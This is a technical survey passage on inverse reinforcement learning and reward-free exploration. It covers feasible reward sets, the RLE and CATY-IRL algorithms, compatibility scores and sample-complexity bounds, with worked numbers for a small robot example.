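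That method used plain counting. Xu and colleagues found that Abbeel and Ng's method and Syed and Schapire's do about as well in these environments when they know the transitions. So they probably did poorly in Reset Cliff because of the models they learned from demonstrations alone, which makes the test good evidence for exploring separately. The test is weak evidence about the split estimate, which could hardly improve on counting here. The split estimate would be better tested in the worst-case environments from the 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues, where every state leads only back to itself. Later states there show no sign of a mistake that could help to correct it, and the error of plain matching grows in proportion to H.

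## How is the set of rewards that explain an expert recovered after reward-free exploration?

IRL aims to recover the reward itself, whereas the imitation game used rewards only to bring the learner closer to the expert. The learner can again start by exploring once without a reward, but infinitely many rewards explain the same expert, so it needs a compact way to describe them.

### One formula for every explanation

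Metelli and colleagues define the feasible reward set as all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 under which no action is better than the expert's. This must hold in every state and at every step, including those the expert never reaches. Zhao and colleagues use the same condition and note that it is stricter than the usual notion of optimality.

A single formula, which they trace to work by Ng and Russell in 2000, generates the whole set. First choose how much reward the expert should expect from each state onwards, $V_h(s)$, with $V_{H+1}=0$. Then choose how much worse each move that the expert avoids should be, $A_h(s,a)\ge 0$. The reward that fits these choices is

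$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h\},$$

where the symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A move is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state. Adding that average to the formula leaves $V_h(s)$ for the expert's moves and $V_h(s)-A_h(s,a)$ for all others, so nothing beats the expert. Conversely, every feasible reward has this form. One only has to take the expert's actual values under that reward as V, and the amounts by which other moves fall short as A.

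In a two-room example, the robot starts in the kitchen or the workshop. At step 1 it tries to stay or leave, with the same success rates as in the earlier example: 0.9 for staying in the kitchen, 0.8 for leaving the kitchen, 0.6 for staying in the workshop, and 0.75 for leaving the workshop. At step 2 it collects the reward for the room it is in, which equals $V_2$. The expert tries to stay in the kitchen and to leave the workshop. The table gives three explanations for this behavior.

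| | Indifferent | Likes the kitchen | Likes the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $V_2$ (kitchen, workshop) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| $V_1$ (kitchen, workshop) | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.75 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| $A_1$ (leaving kitchen, staying in workshop) | 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.35 | 0, 0 |
| Reward for staying in kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Reward for leaving kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for staying in workshop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
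| Reward for leaving workshop | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |

Most people would guess the middle explanation. In the last one, the expert would rather end up in the workshop, but it earns 0.7 for trying to stay in the kitchen. Staying is then worth 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, the same as leaving, so staying is still optimal. No number of demonstrations could distinguish these explanations, because the expert behaves identically under all three.

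For the robot on its 20 cells with a deterministic expert, V has 200 numbers and A has 600, which together equal the 800 numbers in a reward function. The expert's behaviour rules out negative values in A but doesn't fix any of the numbers in V or A.

### Where the model comes in

The middle term of the formula contains the transition probabilities for every move, including those the expert avoids, so IRL needs exploration.

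Suppose the learner has only the demonstrations, in which the expert never leaves the kitchen. Where there are no data, the estimator of Metelli and colleagues treats all next states as equally likely, so it assumes that leaving succeeds half the time. With the values from the last column of the table, it then gives leaving a reward of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. But leaving actually succeeds 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, while staying is worth only 0.8. The recovered reward therefore fails to explain the expert, because staying is suboptimal under it. More demonstrations from the same expert would not help. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), which studies learning from recorded data alone, includes a negative result for the case where all the data come from a deterministic expert.

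With enough data on every move, the problem disappears. Metelli and colleagues prove that each reward in the true set has a partner in the estimated set, and vice versa, such that no entry of the two differs by more than 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where

$$\rho=\max_{h,s,a}\,(H-h+1)\Big(\text{error about the expert}+\sum_{s'}\big|p_h(s'|s,a)-\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\big|\Big).$$

The error about the expert is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the expert ever makes the move, and 0 otherwise. How often the expert makes the move doesn't matter, because an optimal expert makes only optimal moves.

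The formula also shows roughly how much data the learner needs. After n samples of a move, the sum of the absolute errors is about $\sqrt{S/n}$, so the learner needs about H²S/ε² samples to reduce H times this sum to ε. Over all HSA combinations of step, state and move, the total is H³S²A/ε², or 6.4 million samples for the robot. Metelli and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, which holds even for learners with a generative model.

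Their theorem fails, however, if the rewards must be simple. Suppose the left door leads to the kitchen with probability 0.51 and the right door with probability 0.5, and the expert takes the left one. If rewards may depend only on the room, the kitchen must be at least as good as the workshop. A learner that estimates 0.49 instead of 0.51 concludes the opposite. With unrestricted rewards, a tiny extra reward for using the left door would have offset the error. Metelli and colleagues construct similar cases for rewards that stay the same at every step and for rewards that make every inferior move worse by a fixed margin. The mistake is almost harmless in the original environment, since the two doors hardly differ, but an agent using the learned reward in another building might head for the wrong room.

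### Returning a function instead of a set

An infinite set can't be listed, so Zhao and colleagues have the learner estimate the formula instead. This formula, which they call the reward mapping $\mathcal R(V,A)$, turns each choice of V and A into a reward. They allow V and A magnitudes of up to H − h + 1, which is enough to produce every feasible reward between −1 and 1. The mapping also produces some larger rewards, up to 3H per step, all of which make the expert optimal.

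To measure the error, they compare the rewards that the true and the estimated mapping produce from the same V and A:

$$D(\mathcal R,\hat{\mathcal R})=\sup_{V,A}\;\sup_{\pi}\;\max_h\;\mathbb E_{s_h\sim\pi}\big|V_h^\pi(s_h;r)-V_h^\pi(s_h;\hat r)\big|,\qquad r=\mathcal R(V,A),\;\hat r=\hat{\mathcal R}(V,A).$$

Here $V_h^\pi(s;r)$ is the value of policy π under reward r, starting from state s at step h. The distance is small if, for every choice of V and A, each policy has nearly the same value under both rewards in the states it visits.

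In the two-room example, suppose that staying in the kitchen succeeds with probability 0.85 in reality and 0.9 in the model. With a value of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the workshop, the two rewards for staying differ by 0.05. The worst V assigns −1 to the workshop, which doubles the difference to 0.1. If the robot starts in the kitchen and this is the model's only error, the distance is 0.1. If no policy gets the robot to the kitchen in more than one episode in a thousand, the distance is at most 0.0001.

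This weighting by visits makes the target achievable with ordinary episodes, whereas Metelli and colleagues require accuracy in all states, including any that the learner cannot reach. The measure of Zhao and colleagues is stricter in another respect. It compares rewards with the same V and A, while the usual distance between sets matches each reward with the closest one in the other set. Zhao and colleagues also argue that their measure detects errors in the dynamics that the measure in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* misses.

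### Reward Learning with Exploration

The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, called Reward Learning with Exploration (RLE), works as follows:

1. Explore without a reward, using the method of Li and colleagues. The mixture of policies that it finds is called the behaviour policy.
2. Run the behaviour policy for K episodes and ask the expert for feedback at every step, either a move of its own or a yes or no on the learner's move.
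3. Trim the data. For each state, move and step, calculate from the first stage a cautious lower limit on the number of visits, and keep a random selection of at most that many.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting, and note which moves the expert makes.
5. Return the mapping

$$\hat r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}\hat p_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{a\text{ not seen from the expert}\}-b_h(s,a).$$

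The trimming is there for the proof and serves the same purpose as the subsampling of Li and colleagues.

The penalty $b_h(s,a)$ covers the possible error in the estimated average. If the learner has kept n samples of a move, the penalty is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N\cdot\text{variance of }V_{h+1}}{n}}+\frac{H\log\mathcal N}{n},$$

with a cap of the order of H. The number $\mathcal N$ is the size of a grid over the possible values V, as in the work of Li and colleagues, so its logarithm is at most about S.

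Asking the expert at every step is unnecessary, and it would take a great many queries because K runs into the millions for the robot. The learner uses the feedback only to find out which moves the expert makes. If the expert is deterministic and names its move, one answer for each cell and step is sufficient, so 200 answers would be enough. An expert that varies its moves requires more. Zhao and colleagues assume that it makes each of its moves with probability at least Δ, so the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ answers for each cell and step to see them all.

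### Why the estimated reward should be too low

The penalty makes the estimated reward lower than the true reward almost everywhere, which Zhao and colleagues call pessimism. This protects against a planner's tendency to choose actions whose rewards were overestimated by chance.

Suppose that, in the explanation where the expert likes the workshop, $A_1$ for leaving the kitchen is changed to 0.5. The true reward for leaving is then 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.5. If the learner has tried to leave only twice and failed both times, which happens with probability 0.2² = 4%, it concludes that leaving never works and estimates the reward as 0.8 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.3. An agent that plans with this estimate in the real environment values leaving at 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 and staying at 0.8, so it leaves. Under the true reward, it gets 0.3 instead of the 0.8 it would get by staying. But the penalty is large after only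 two tries. If it is 1, the estimated reward drops to −0.7, and the agent stays because it values leaving at only 0.1.

The general argument takes one line. Let r be a feasible reward, $\hat r$ its estimate and $\hat\pi$ the best policy under $\hat r$. If the estimate is never too high, and the expert's value under it is at most ε too low, then

$$V^{\hat\pi}(r)\;\ge\;V^{\hat\pi}(\hat r)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^E}(\hat r)\;\ge\;V^{\pi^E}(r)-\epsilon\;=\;V^*(r)-\epsilon .$$

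The first step uses pessimism, the second uses the optimality of $\hat\pi$ for $\hat r$, and the last uses the optimality of the expert for $r$. If the agent plans in the learned model instead of the real environment, the model's error adds to the total error.

Zhao and colleagues describe pessimism as necessary for this guarantee, which is true if the estimate is known to be accurate only for the expert's policy. But RLE guarantees accuracy for every policy, so the first step holds without pessimism up to an error of ε. The total loss is then at most 2ε instead of ε, so after thorough exploration pessimism improves the bound by no more than a constant factor.

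Pessimism matters more when the agent doesn't explore. The last two steps of RLE can be run on their own as Reward Learning with Pessimism, an algorithm that accepts any recorded data with expert feedback. If the data are the expert's own episodes, H³S log $\mathcal N$/ε² of them are enough for the guarantee above, for rewards between −1 and 1. But the agent then does well largely because the learned reward heavily penalises everything the expert did not do, so planning with it amounts to copying the expert. For the robot, the bound is 1.6 million demonstrations, compared with 4,000 for behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning is therefore a better choice than recovering rewards for anyone who only wants to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment.

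Exploration makes the learned reward accurate for policies that differ from the expert's. This is useful when the environment changes and the best policy visits states the expert avoided. Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees for this case too, if the new environment is similar enough to the old one.

### How many episodes it takes

The number of episodes follows from how well the behaviour policy covers the environment. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be its occupancy measure. For any other policy π, the ratios $d_h^\pi(s,a)/\mu_h(s,a)$ add up to at most about HSA. After K episodes, the penalty for a move is about $H\sqrt{\log\mathcal N/(K\mu_h(s,a))}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total penalty along π is then at most

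$$H\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal N}{K}}\;\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a} d_h^\pi(s,a)}\;\sqrt{\sum_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{H^4SA\log\mathcal N}{K}} .$$

Setting this equal to ε gives the upper bound of Zhao and colleagues,

$$\frac{H^4SA\log\mathcal N}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{episodes}.$$

With log $\mathcal N$ = S, the robot needs 64 million. RF-Express needs fewer by a factor of H to prepare for every reward, because its variance argument relies on an episode's rewards adding up to at most H. That argument fails for the much larger rewards that the mapping also produces.

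The lower bound that Zhao and colleagues prove for the same task is

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{H^3SA\,\min(S,A)}{\epsilon^2}\right),$$

or 1.28 million episodes for the robot. The two bounds agree up to a factor of H and logarithms if there are at least as many actions as states. Most environments have far more states than actions, and for the robot the gap is a factor of 50, of which H accounts for 10 and S/A for 5.

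The factor of S/A probably comes more from the proof than from the problem itself. Zhao and colleagues attribute the minimum to technicalities in their construction, and there is a direct argument that methods like RLE, which calculate rewards from an estimated model, need the full factor S. Set A to zero, and let V be the values that the model gives some policy π under some reward. The true and estimated mappings then differ at each move by the one-step error $\sum_{s'}(\hat p_h-p_h)(s'|s,a)V_{h+1}(s')$. Summed along π, these errors equal the model's error in evaluating π. An accurate reward mapping therefore requires a model with the uniform policy evaluation property, which is enough to plan for any reward. (The penalties change this only by a constant factor.) So the lower bound for reward-free exploration applies, which *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*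 gives as H³S²A/ε². Watching the expert does not avoid this bound, since an expert that makes the same move everywhere reveals nothing about the dynamics. For the robot, the bound is 6.4 million episodes, which leaves a gap of only a factor of H.

Zhao and colleagues ask in their paper's title whether IRL is harder than standard reinforcement learning. By these bounds, the robot needs 320,000 episodes to find a good policy for one known reward, and 200 times as many to recover the whole mapping. Allowing for every possible V accounts for a factor of 20 of this increase, and a learner that considers only a small family of value functions avoids most of that factor.

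### A condition on ε that no robot could meet

The upper bound comes with a condition. The theorem applies only if

$$\epsilon\le H^{-9}(SA)^{-6}.$$

For the robot, the right-hand side is 1/(10⁹ × 80⁶), or about 4 × 10⁻²¹. At that accuracy, the formula gives about 10⁴⁸ episodes. The theorem does not show that 64 million episodes are enough for ε = 0.5.

The problem is the first stage, in which RLE runs NH episodes to find its behaviour policy, with N of the order of $\sqrt{H^9S^7A^7K}$. With K = 64 million, this stage would take about 10¹⁶ episodes. This number grows only with the square root of K, so the main term eventually exceeds it, but for the robot this happens only when ε falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The condition in the theorem is far stricter than this calculation suggests, so a more careful proof could presumably relax it, but the result would still be useless in practice.

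The cheaper preparation in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, with its H⁴S²A/ε episodes, would remove the obstacle. That paper does not deal with IRL, but its coverage guarantee is of the kind that RLE needs. It divides the combinations of step, state and move into two groups. Over those that the exploration policy visits often enough, the ratios $d_h^\pi/\mu_h$ add up to at most about HSA, so the calculation above goes through unchanged. Any policy makes the remaining moves fewer than about ε/H times per episode on average. The estimated reward for such a move is wrong by at most the order of H, so together they add an error of about ε. The whole procedure would then cost about

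$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{H^4S^2A}{\epsilon}\ \text{episodes}.$$

For the robot at ε = 0.5, the two terms are 64 million and 32 million, and the first is larger whenever ε is below 1. Someone would still have to write the full proof, including the trimming step, but the tiny ε looks like a weakness of the exploration method available in 2023 rather than of the two-stage approach.

### What exploration cannot settle

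Even with a perfect model of the environment, the learner's exact feasible set would contain the zero reward, the reward that favors the kitchen and the reward that favors the workshop. Exploration removes errors about the environment but doesn't determine which of these rewards the expert has. Two recent papers address this ambiguity, but the learner doesn't explore in either.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, choose a single reward to use in a new environment by taking the average, or centroid, of a bounded part of the feasible set. Since the value of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards, its average value over all these rewards equals its value under the centroid. Planning with the centroid therefore finds the policy with the highest average value over these rewards. Lazzati and Metelli estimate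 the centroid from recorded demonstrations alone. Planning with it still requires a model of the new environment, which a reward-free first stage could supply if the agent has none.

Other demonstrators can also narrow the set. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) combine several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far it falls short of the optimum. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. If all rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set when its limit is smaller than the share of time it spends on moves that nobody has shown before, divided by the number of moves already shown. For example, if the earlier demonstrators have shown ten moves and the new one spends 20% of its time on others, a limit below 0.02 guarantees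 that the set shrinks.

Coverage also helps here, but it has to come from demonstrators, because a learner that explores the left-hand corridor finds out where it leads but not whether anyone would want to go there. Kim and colleagues' constraints also include the transition probabilities of every move, even those no demonstrator has made, so a learner without a model would need to explore before applying the constraints exactly.

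## Can demonstrations make exploration cheaper when every reward must be judged?

The feasible reward set contains only rewards under which the expert is exactly optimal, and it treats all others as equally wrong. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024, the published version of their preprint) replaces this yes-or-no test with a score. A learner that can score any reward doesn't have to describe an infinite set, because people can suggest rewards for it to judge one at a time. The learner usually has the demonstrations before it starts to explore, so they might show it which parts of the environment it can skip.

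### A score for every reward

The score of a reward r is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best policy under r:

$$\mathcal C(r)=V^*(r)-V^{\pi^E}(r).$$

Lazzati and colleagues call this the reward's (non)compatibility with the expert, because a higher score means a worse fit. The feasible set consists of the rewards that score zero.

In their example, an expert chooses once among a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup, and takes the muffin. The table gives the expert's true reward and three wrong guesses at it.

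| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers cake | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Likes only soup | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Likes soup and muffins | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes all three guesses, but the score distinguishes the nearly correct guess, which puts the reward for cake slightly too high, from the guess that the expert likes only soup. The soup guess scores 2, the highest possible score for one choice with rewards between −1 and 1.

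The reward in the last row puts soup, which the expert hates, above everything else, but the score cannot detect this and is still only 0.01. It matches the reward that slightly prefers cake, except that cake and soup are swapped. Since the expert always takes the muffin, we cannot tell the two rewards apart from the demonstrations.

A low score therefore doesn't make a reward safe to optimize. An agent that maximized the reward in the last row would choose the soup and get −1 under the true reward instead of 1. Even a score of zero doesn't make a reward safe, because the zero reward also scores zero. In an appendix, Lazzati and colleagues show that a learned reward is safe to optimize if every near-optimal policy under it behaves almost like the expert. A reward of 1 for the muffin and −1 for everything else meets this condition, but an agent that maximizes it only copies the expert.

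They point out that the guarantees for recovering the feasible set have the same limit. Those guarantees ensure an accurate estimate of the expert's reward for someone who already knows the values V and A that generate it, but the demonstrations do not reveal V or A.

The score also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing the soup lover's reward by 200 leaves the order of preferences unchanged but reduces the score from 2 to 0.01. Dividing the expert's value by the best possible value, instead of subtracting, removes the effect of scale, but then adding a constant to every reward changes the result. Lazzati and colleagues show that a measure unaffected by either change can show only which of two values is larger. Anyone comparing the scores of several rewards should therefore put the rewards on a common scale first.

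### Two estimates and a subtraction

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL (a contraction of "compatibility for IRL"), estimates the two values in the score from separate data:

1. Explore without a reward, using RF-Express, and learn a model.
2. When someone proposes a reward r, plan for it in the model and record the value of the best plan.
3. Add up the reward r along each demonstration and take the average. This estimates the expert's value.
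4. Subtract the expert's value from the best value, and accept r if the difference is at most a chosen threshold.

In the example of the robot with the kitchen and the workshop, the model learned from 200 episodes of exploration puts the value of the best plan at 0.87 for ending in the kitchen and 0.76 for ending in the workshop. Suppose the robot also has 200 demonstrations, of which 165 end in the kitchen and 35 in the workshop. The expert's value is then 0.825 under the kitchen reward and 0.175 under the workshop reward. Subtracting these from the best plans' values gives estimated scores of 0.045 and 0.585. With a threshold of 0.1, CATY-IRL accepts the kitchen reward and rejects the workshop reward. Both decisions are right, since the scores under the true probabilities from the earlier example would be 0 and 0.575.

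If each estimated value is within ε/2 of the truth, the estimated score is within ε. Rewards whose true score is within ε of the threshold may therefore be wrongly accepted or rejected, and the user can choose which mistake to avoid by setting the threshold. A threshold of ε accepts every reward in the feasible set, but also some with true scores as high as 2ε. For the robot on its 20 cells, with ε = 0.5, the expert could fall short of the optimal value by 1 over the whole episode under such a reward.

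Step 2 requires accurate values and not just good plans, which RF-Express provides because it guarantees uniform policy evaluation.

In 2025 Lazzati and colleagues extended the score to experts who are known to be imperfect. If the expert is known to fall short of the optimum by between L and U, a reward's score is the distance from the expert's shortfall under that reward to this range. With a range from 0.5 to 1, a reward under which the expert falls short by only 0.2 scores 0.3, since the expert is known to be worse than that. The algorithm needs no additional data, because only the last subtraction changes.

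### What the two budgets come to

To judge every reward between −1 and 1, CATY-IRL needs

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac1\delta\ \text{demonstrations}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\ \text{episodes of its own,}$$

up to further logarithms. For the robot, this is 320,000 demonstrations and 6.4 million episodes.

For one reward chosen in advance, the expert's total in an episode lies between −H and H, so its average over H²/ε² demonstrations, or 400 for the robot, is accurate to about ε. To cover all rewards, it is enough to consider the extreme ones, which assign 1 or −1 to every combination of step, state and action, because the estimation error is largest for one of them. There are $2^{HSA}$ extreme rewards, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of that count, which adds a factor of HSA.

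This argument overestimates the number of demonstrations needed because it treats the extreme rewards as unrelated. The error for the worst reward is the L1 distance between the expert's true and estimated occupancy measures, and summing the counting errors directly gives H²SA/ε² demonstrations, or 32,000. If the expert is deterministic, the factor of A drops out and the robot needs 8,000. Lazzati and colleagues mention that the split estimate of Xu and colleagues could reduce the number further in that case. They give its rate with ε² in the denominator, but Xu and colleagues prove a rate with ε instead, which gives 1,265 demonstrations.

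The 6.4 million episodes CATY-IRL collects are exactly what RF-Express needs to plan for every reward. CATY-IRL doesn't use the demonstrations during collection, though it might seem that doing so could reduce the number of episodes needed.

### Why the demonstrations do not help

Lazzati and colleagues (2025) give a small example in which no number of demonstrations can determine the score. From the starting state, the first action always leads to state $s_1$. The second leads to $s_2$ in one version of the environment and to $s_1$ in the other. The expert always takes the first action, so both versions produce the same demonstrations. Suppose the reward is 1 in the starting state and in $s_2$, and 0 in $s_1$. If the second action leads to $s_1$, the expert is optimal and the reward scores 0. If it leads to $s_2$, the expert has missed a reward of 1, so the score is 1.

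They use the example to study learners that have only recorded data. Such a learner can at best report the lowest and highest scores that its data allow, here 0 and 1. A learner that can explore would try the second action to find the actual score.

A larger construction in the appendix of the 2024 preprint by Lazzati and colleagues shows how much exploration this takes in the worst case. It uses the same kind of tree as the lower bounds for reward-free exploration. The learner chooses when to set off, which leaf to go to and which action to take there, and then lands in a random end state. The expert never enters the tree, because its first action takes it into a side state from which it never returns. No matter how many demonstrations the learner gets, they show only that side state. The proof even assumes that the learner knows the expert's exact occupancy measure.

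The construction for a single known reward has two end states, a good one that earns 1 per step late in the episode and a bad one that earns nothing. Every action at every leaf leads to each end state with probability 1/2, except that one action, at one leaf and one step, may lead to the good state slightly more often. If this exception exists, the best possible value is higher by 2ε, so no single estimate can be within ε of the truth in both cases, and the learner has to look for the exception.

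This is like having many coins, one of which may be biased. If five steps remain after the leaf and ε = 0.05, the bias is 0.02, and telling a coin that lands heads 52% of the time from a fair one takes on the order of 1/0.02² = 2,500 tosses. In general, it takes about H²/ε² tosses. There are on the order of HSA coins, one for each combination of step, leaf and action, and the learner can toss only one per episode. It therefore needs about H³SA/ε² episodes even to judge a single reward.

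Lazzati and colleagues get the second factor of S by using a number of end states proportional to S instead of two. As in the lower bound of Jin and colleagues, each action at a leaf is slightly more likely to lead to some end states than to others, in a hidden pattern. The exception is one reference action, which leads to all end states with equal probability.

Take any two sufficiently different patterns for the same action. Someone can put a reward of 1 on the end states that only the first pattern favours and −1 on those that only the second favours. Under the first pattern, the action is then better than the reference action by more than 2ε. Under the second pattern it is worse, so the learner can do no better than take the reference action. The two patterns therefore give different best values, and a learner that can estimate the best value for every reward must have identified the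 pattern. This takes about S times as many observations as finding one biased coin. The total is

$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\Big(S+\log\frac1\delta\Big)\right)$$

episodes, which CATY-IRL matches up to logarithms. The proof assumes that ε is below about 1/256, so for the robot at ε = 0.5 the bound is only a guide.

The proof also works for plausible rewards after a small change to the construction. In the original version with two end states, the expert collects no reward while the best policy reaches the good state half the time, so the score is large whether or not a coin is biased. A learner looking for plausible explanations could reject such a reward without knowing its exact score. If the side state instead gives a reward of 1/2 per step late in the episode, the expert does exactly as well as a policy that uses a fair coin. The score is then 0 if all the coins are fair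 and 2ε if one is biased, so the learner has to search just as hard to decide whether the reward fits. The same change works in the version with many end states.

Demonstrations can help a little in easier environments, since they also contain transitions. Lazzati and colleagues leave these transitions out of the model to keep the analysis simple, and note that including them might improve performance in practice. For the robot, 8,000 demonstrations would add little to 6.4 million episodes, and they would mostly cover places the expert visits often.

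### When there are only a few candidates

If someone has narrowed the possibilities down to a few rewards before exploration starts, the learner doesn't have to prepare for all of them. CATY-IRL then replaces RF-Express with BPI-UCBVI, a single-reward method from the same paper by Ménard and colleagues, and runs it once for each candidate. With N candidates, it needs

$$\frac{H^2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac N\delta\ \text{demonstrations}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^3SA}{\epsilon^2}\,N\log\frac N\delta\ \text{episodes.}$$

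For one reward, that comes to 400 demonstrations and 320,000 episodes for the robot. The second factor of S is gone, but the expert did not remove it. A learner that only wanted a good policy for this reward would need as many episodes without demonstrations, and by the coin argument an expert cannot reduce that number in the worst case.

In 2025 Lazzati and colleagues specified that CATY-IRL runs a separate search for each of the N candidate rewards as long as N log(N/δ) is at most S + log(1/δ), which for the robot means up to four candidates. The appendix of the 2024 preprint had set the threshold at log N = S, which would have allowed the robot about 485 million candidates. That threshold accounted for the small increase in confidence that each additional reward requires but not for the additional search, even though the pseudocode runs one search per reward.

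### Between a few rewards and all of them

With 100 candidate rewards, separate searches would take the robot 32 million episodes, five times as many as RF-Express. The theorem therefore uses RF-Express, which adds a second factor of S, even though 100 rewards are far fewer than all possible rewards. The lower bounds don't show whether 100 rewards require that factor, because the bound that includes it applies only if the learner must judge every reward.

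Reward-agnostic exploration prepares for a fixed list of N rewards, using a number of episodes that grows only with log N. It seems suited to this problem, but the method of Li and colleagues underestimates the value of the policy it returns for each reward, and CATY-IRL needs that value. A second batch of episodes from the same mixture of policies should solve this, because the learner has already chosen one policy per reward and chance errors in the new data cannot have influenced the choice. Evaluating one fixed policy from such data takes about H³SA/ε² episodes, and evaluating N of them increases this only by a factor of log N. The learner would therefore need roughly twice as many episodes as reward-agnostic exploration alone, and would still avoid the second factor of S.

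This is a sketch, not a theorem from either paper. The approach would also need the start-up episodes that exploring for a fixed list requires, so for the robot, RF-Express still needs fewer episodes unless ε is well below 0.1.

Another way to limit the class is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For this case, Lazzati and colleagues give a bound of H³d/ε² demonstrations instead of H³SA/ε². The learner only needs to know how much of each feature the expert collects on average, not how often the expert makes each move. With three features, the number of demonstrations the robot needs falls from 320,000 to 12,000.

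The number of exploration episodes remains at H³S²A/ε², because CATY-IRL still runs RF-Express. Knowing a cell's features doesn't help the robot predict which cell it will reach next. However, simple rewards could reduce the number of episodes needed, because the learner would only have to be right about the distinctions that these rewards can express. The hidden-pattern construction behind the lower bound needs rewards that can pick out almost any group of end states, and a few features usually can't do this, so the bound does not show that linear rewards require the second factor of S.

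Whether a fixed list would help depends on whether the weights change between steps. Lazzati and colleagues allow them to differ at every step, so three features give the robot 30 free numbers. A fixed list wouldn't help in that case, because a fine grid over 30 weights is no smaller than the grid over 20 state values that covers all rewards. If the weights stay the same throughout the episode, there are only three free numbers, and a fixed list could reduce the factor S to about three, up to logarithms.

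### One data set for many kinds of task

Since the same exploration serves both planning and judging rewards, Lazzati and colleagues propose a more general problem called objective-free exploration. The learner knows a class of tasks but not which of them it will have to solve. It must explore so that it can afterwards solve any task in the class to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Reward-free exploration is the special case in which every task is to find a good policy for some reward.

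The preprint describes a warehouse where different robots label objects, fill shelves and carry products from one side to the other. An engineer can write down a reward for some of these jobs, while for others it is easier to infer the reward from a person's demonstration. Because all the robots face the same dynamics, the warehouse would have to explore only once for both kinds of job.

Lazzati and colleagues prove that reward-free exploration is sufficient for reinforcement learning and for judging rewards, and that in the worst case no other strategy needs substantially fewer episodes. They name two further candidates without proving that they belong in the class:

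- In matching performance, the learner receives a reward and a target value, and must find a policy whose value is as close as possible to the target.
- In imitation from observation alone, it sees which states a demonstrator visits but not the actions, and the demonstrator may have a different body or different actions available.

They say they lack an upper bound on the number of episodes needed to match performance, but uniform policy evaluation provides one. Suppose the model gives every policy a value within ε of its true value, and the learner picks the policy whose value in the model is closest to the target. The model's error is at most ε for this policy and at most ε for the policy whose true value is closest, so the learner's policy is at most 2ε further from the target than the best choice. RF-Express thus needs about H³S²A/ε² episodes for this task too. The lower bound for reward-free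 exploration also applies, because a target that no policy can reach turns the task into ordinary planning.

In their version of imitation from observation, the target value is the reward that the demonstrator's states would earn, and the learner receives the reward function after exploring, so the upper bound also applies. In most imitation problems the learner never receives the reward function, but it can still match the demonstrator's visits inside the model, as MB-TAIL does, using states alone.

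The lower bound is less certain for this task. Lazzati and colleagues show that the learner needs the full amount of exploration if it sees the demonstrator's states only afterwards, because it has to prepare for any states the demonstrator might visit. Their proof doesn't cover a learner that sees those states before exploring, because it may be able to concentrate on reaching them.

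## What is saved by exploring only where the expert's reward is still uncertain?

A learner can focus its exploration if it can consult the expert along the way. In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi introduced AceIRL, which does this. After each batch of episodes, it estimates where the expert's reward is still uncertain and plans the next batch to reduce that uncertainty. To their knowledge, it was the first active IRL method with a bound on the amount of data needed that didn't require a generative model.

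In the AceIRL paper's illustration, the learner stands where four paths meet, each leading to a different object, and the expert recommends the path to a carrot. The expert may like carrots best, or it may prefer the treasure at the end of another path that is too difficult to take. The learner can only find out how difficult that path is by trying it, but it does not need to know every path equally well. AceIRL tries to save episodes by identifying which details matter.

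### Combining two kinds of error

The formula for the feasible reward set builds each reward from values V and A, the transition probabilities and the expert's choices. If the learner puts its estimates into the formula with the same V and A, the error in the reward comes only from those estimates. Lindner and colleagues bound it by

$$|r_h-\hat r_h|(s,a)\;\le\;A_h(s,a)\,\big|\pi^E_h(a|s)-\hat\pi^E_h(a|s)\big|+\sum_{s'}V_{h+1}(s')\,\big|p(s'|s,a)-\hat p(s'|s,a)\big| .$$

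The first term is the error about the expert and the second is the error about the environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, V and A are at most about H − h. Both kinds of error shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of tries, so AceIRL gives each move a reward uncertainty of

$$C_h(s,a)=(H-h)\,\min\Big\{1,\;2\sqrt{\frac{2\ell}{n_h(s,a)}}\Big\},$$

where ℓ is a logarithmic factor.

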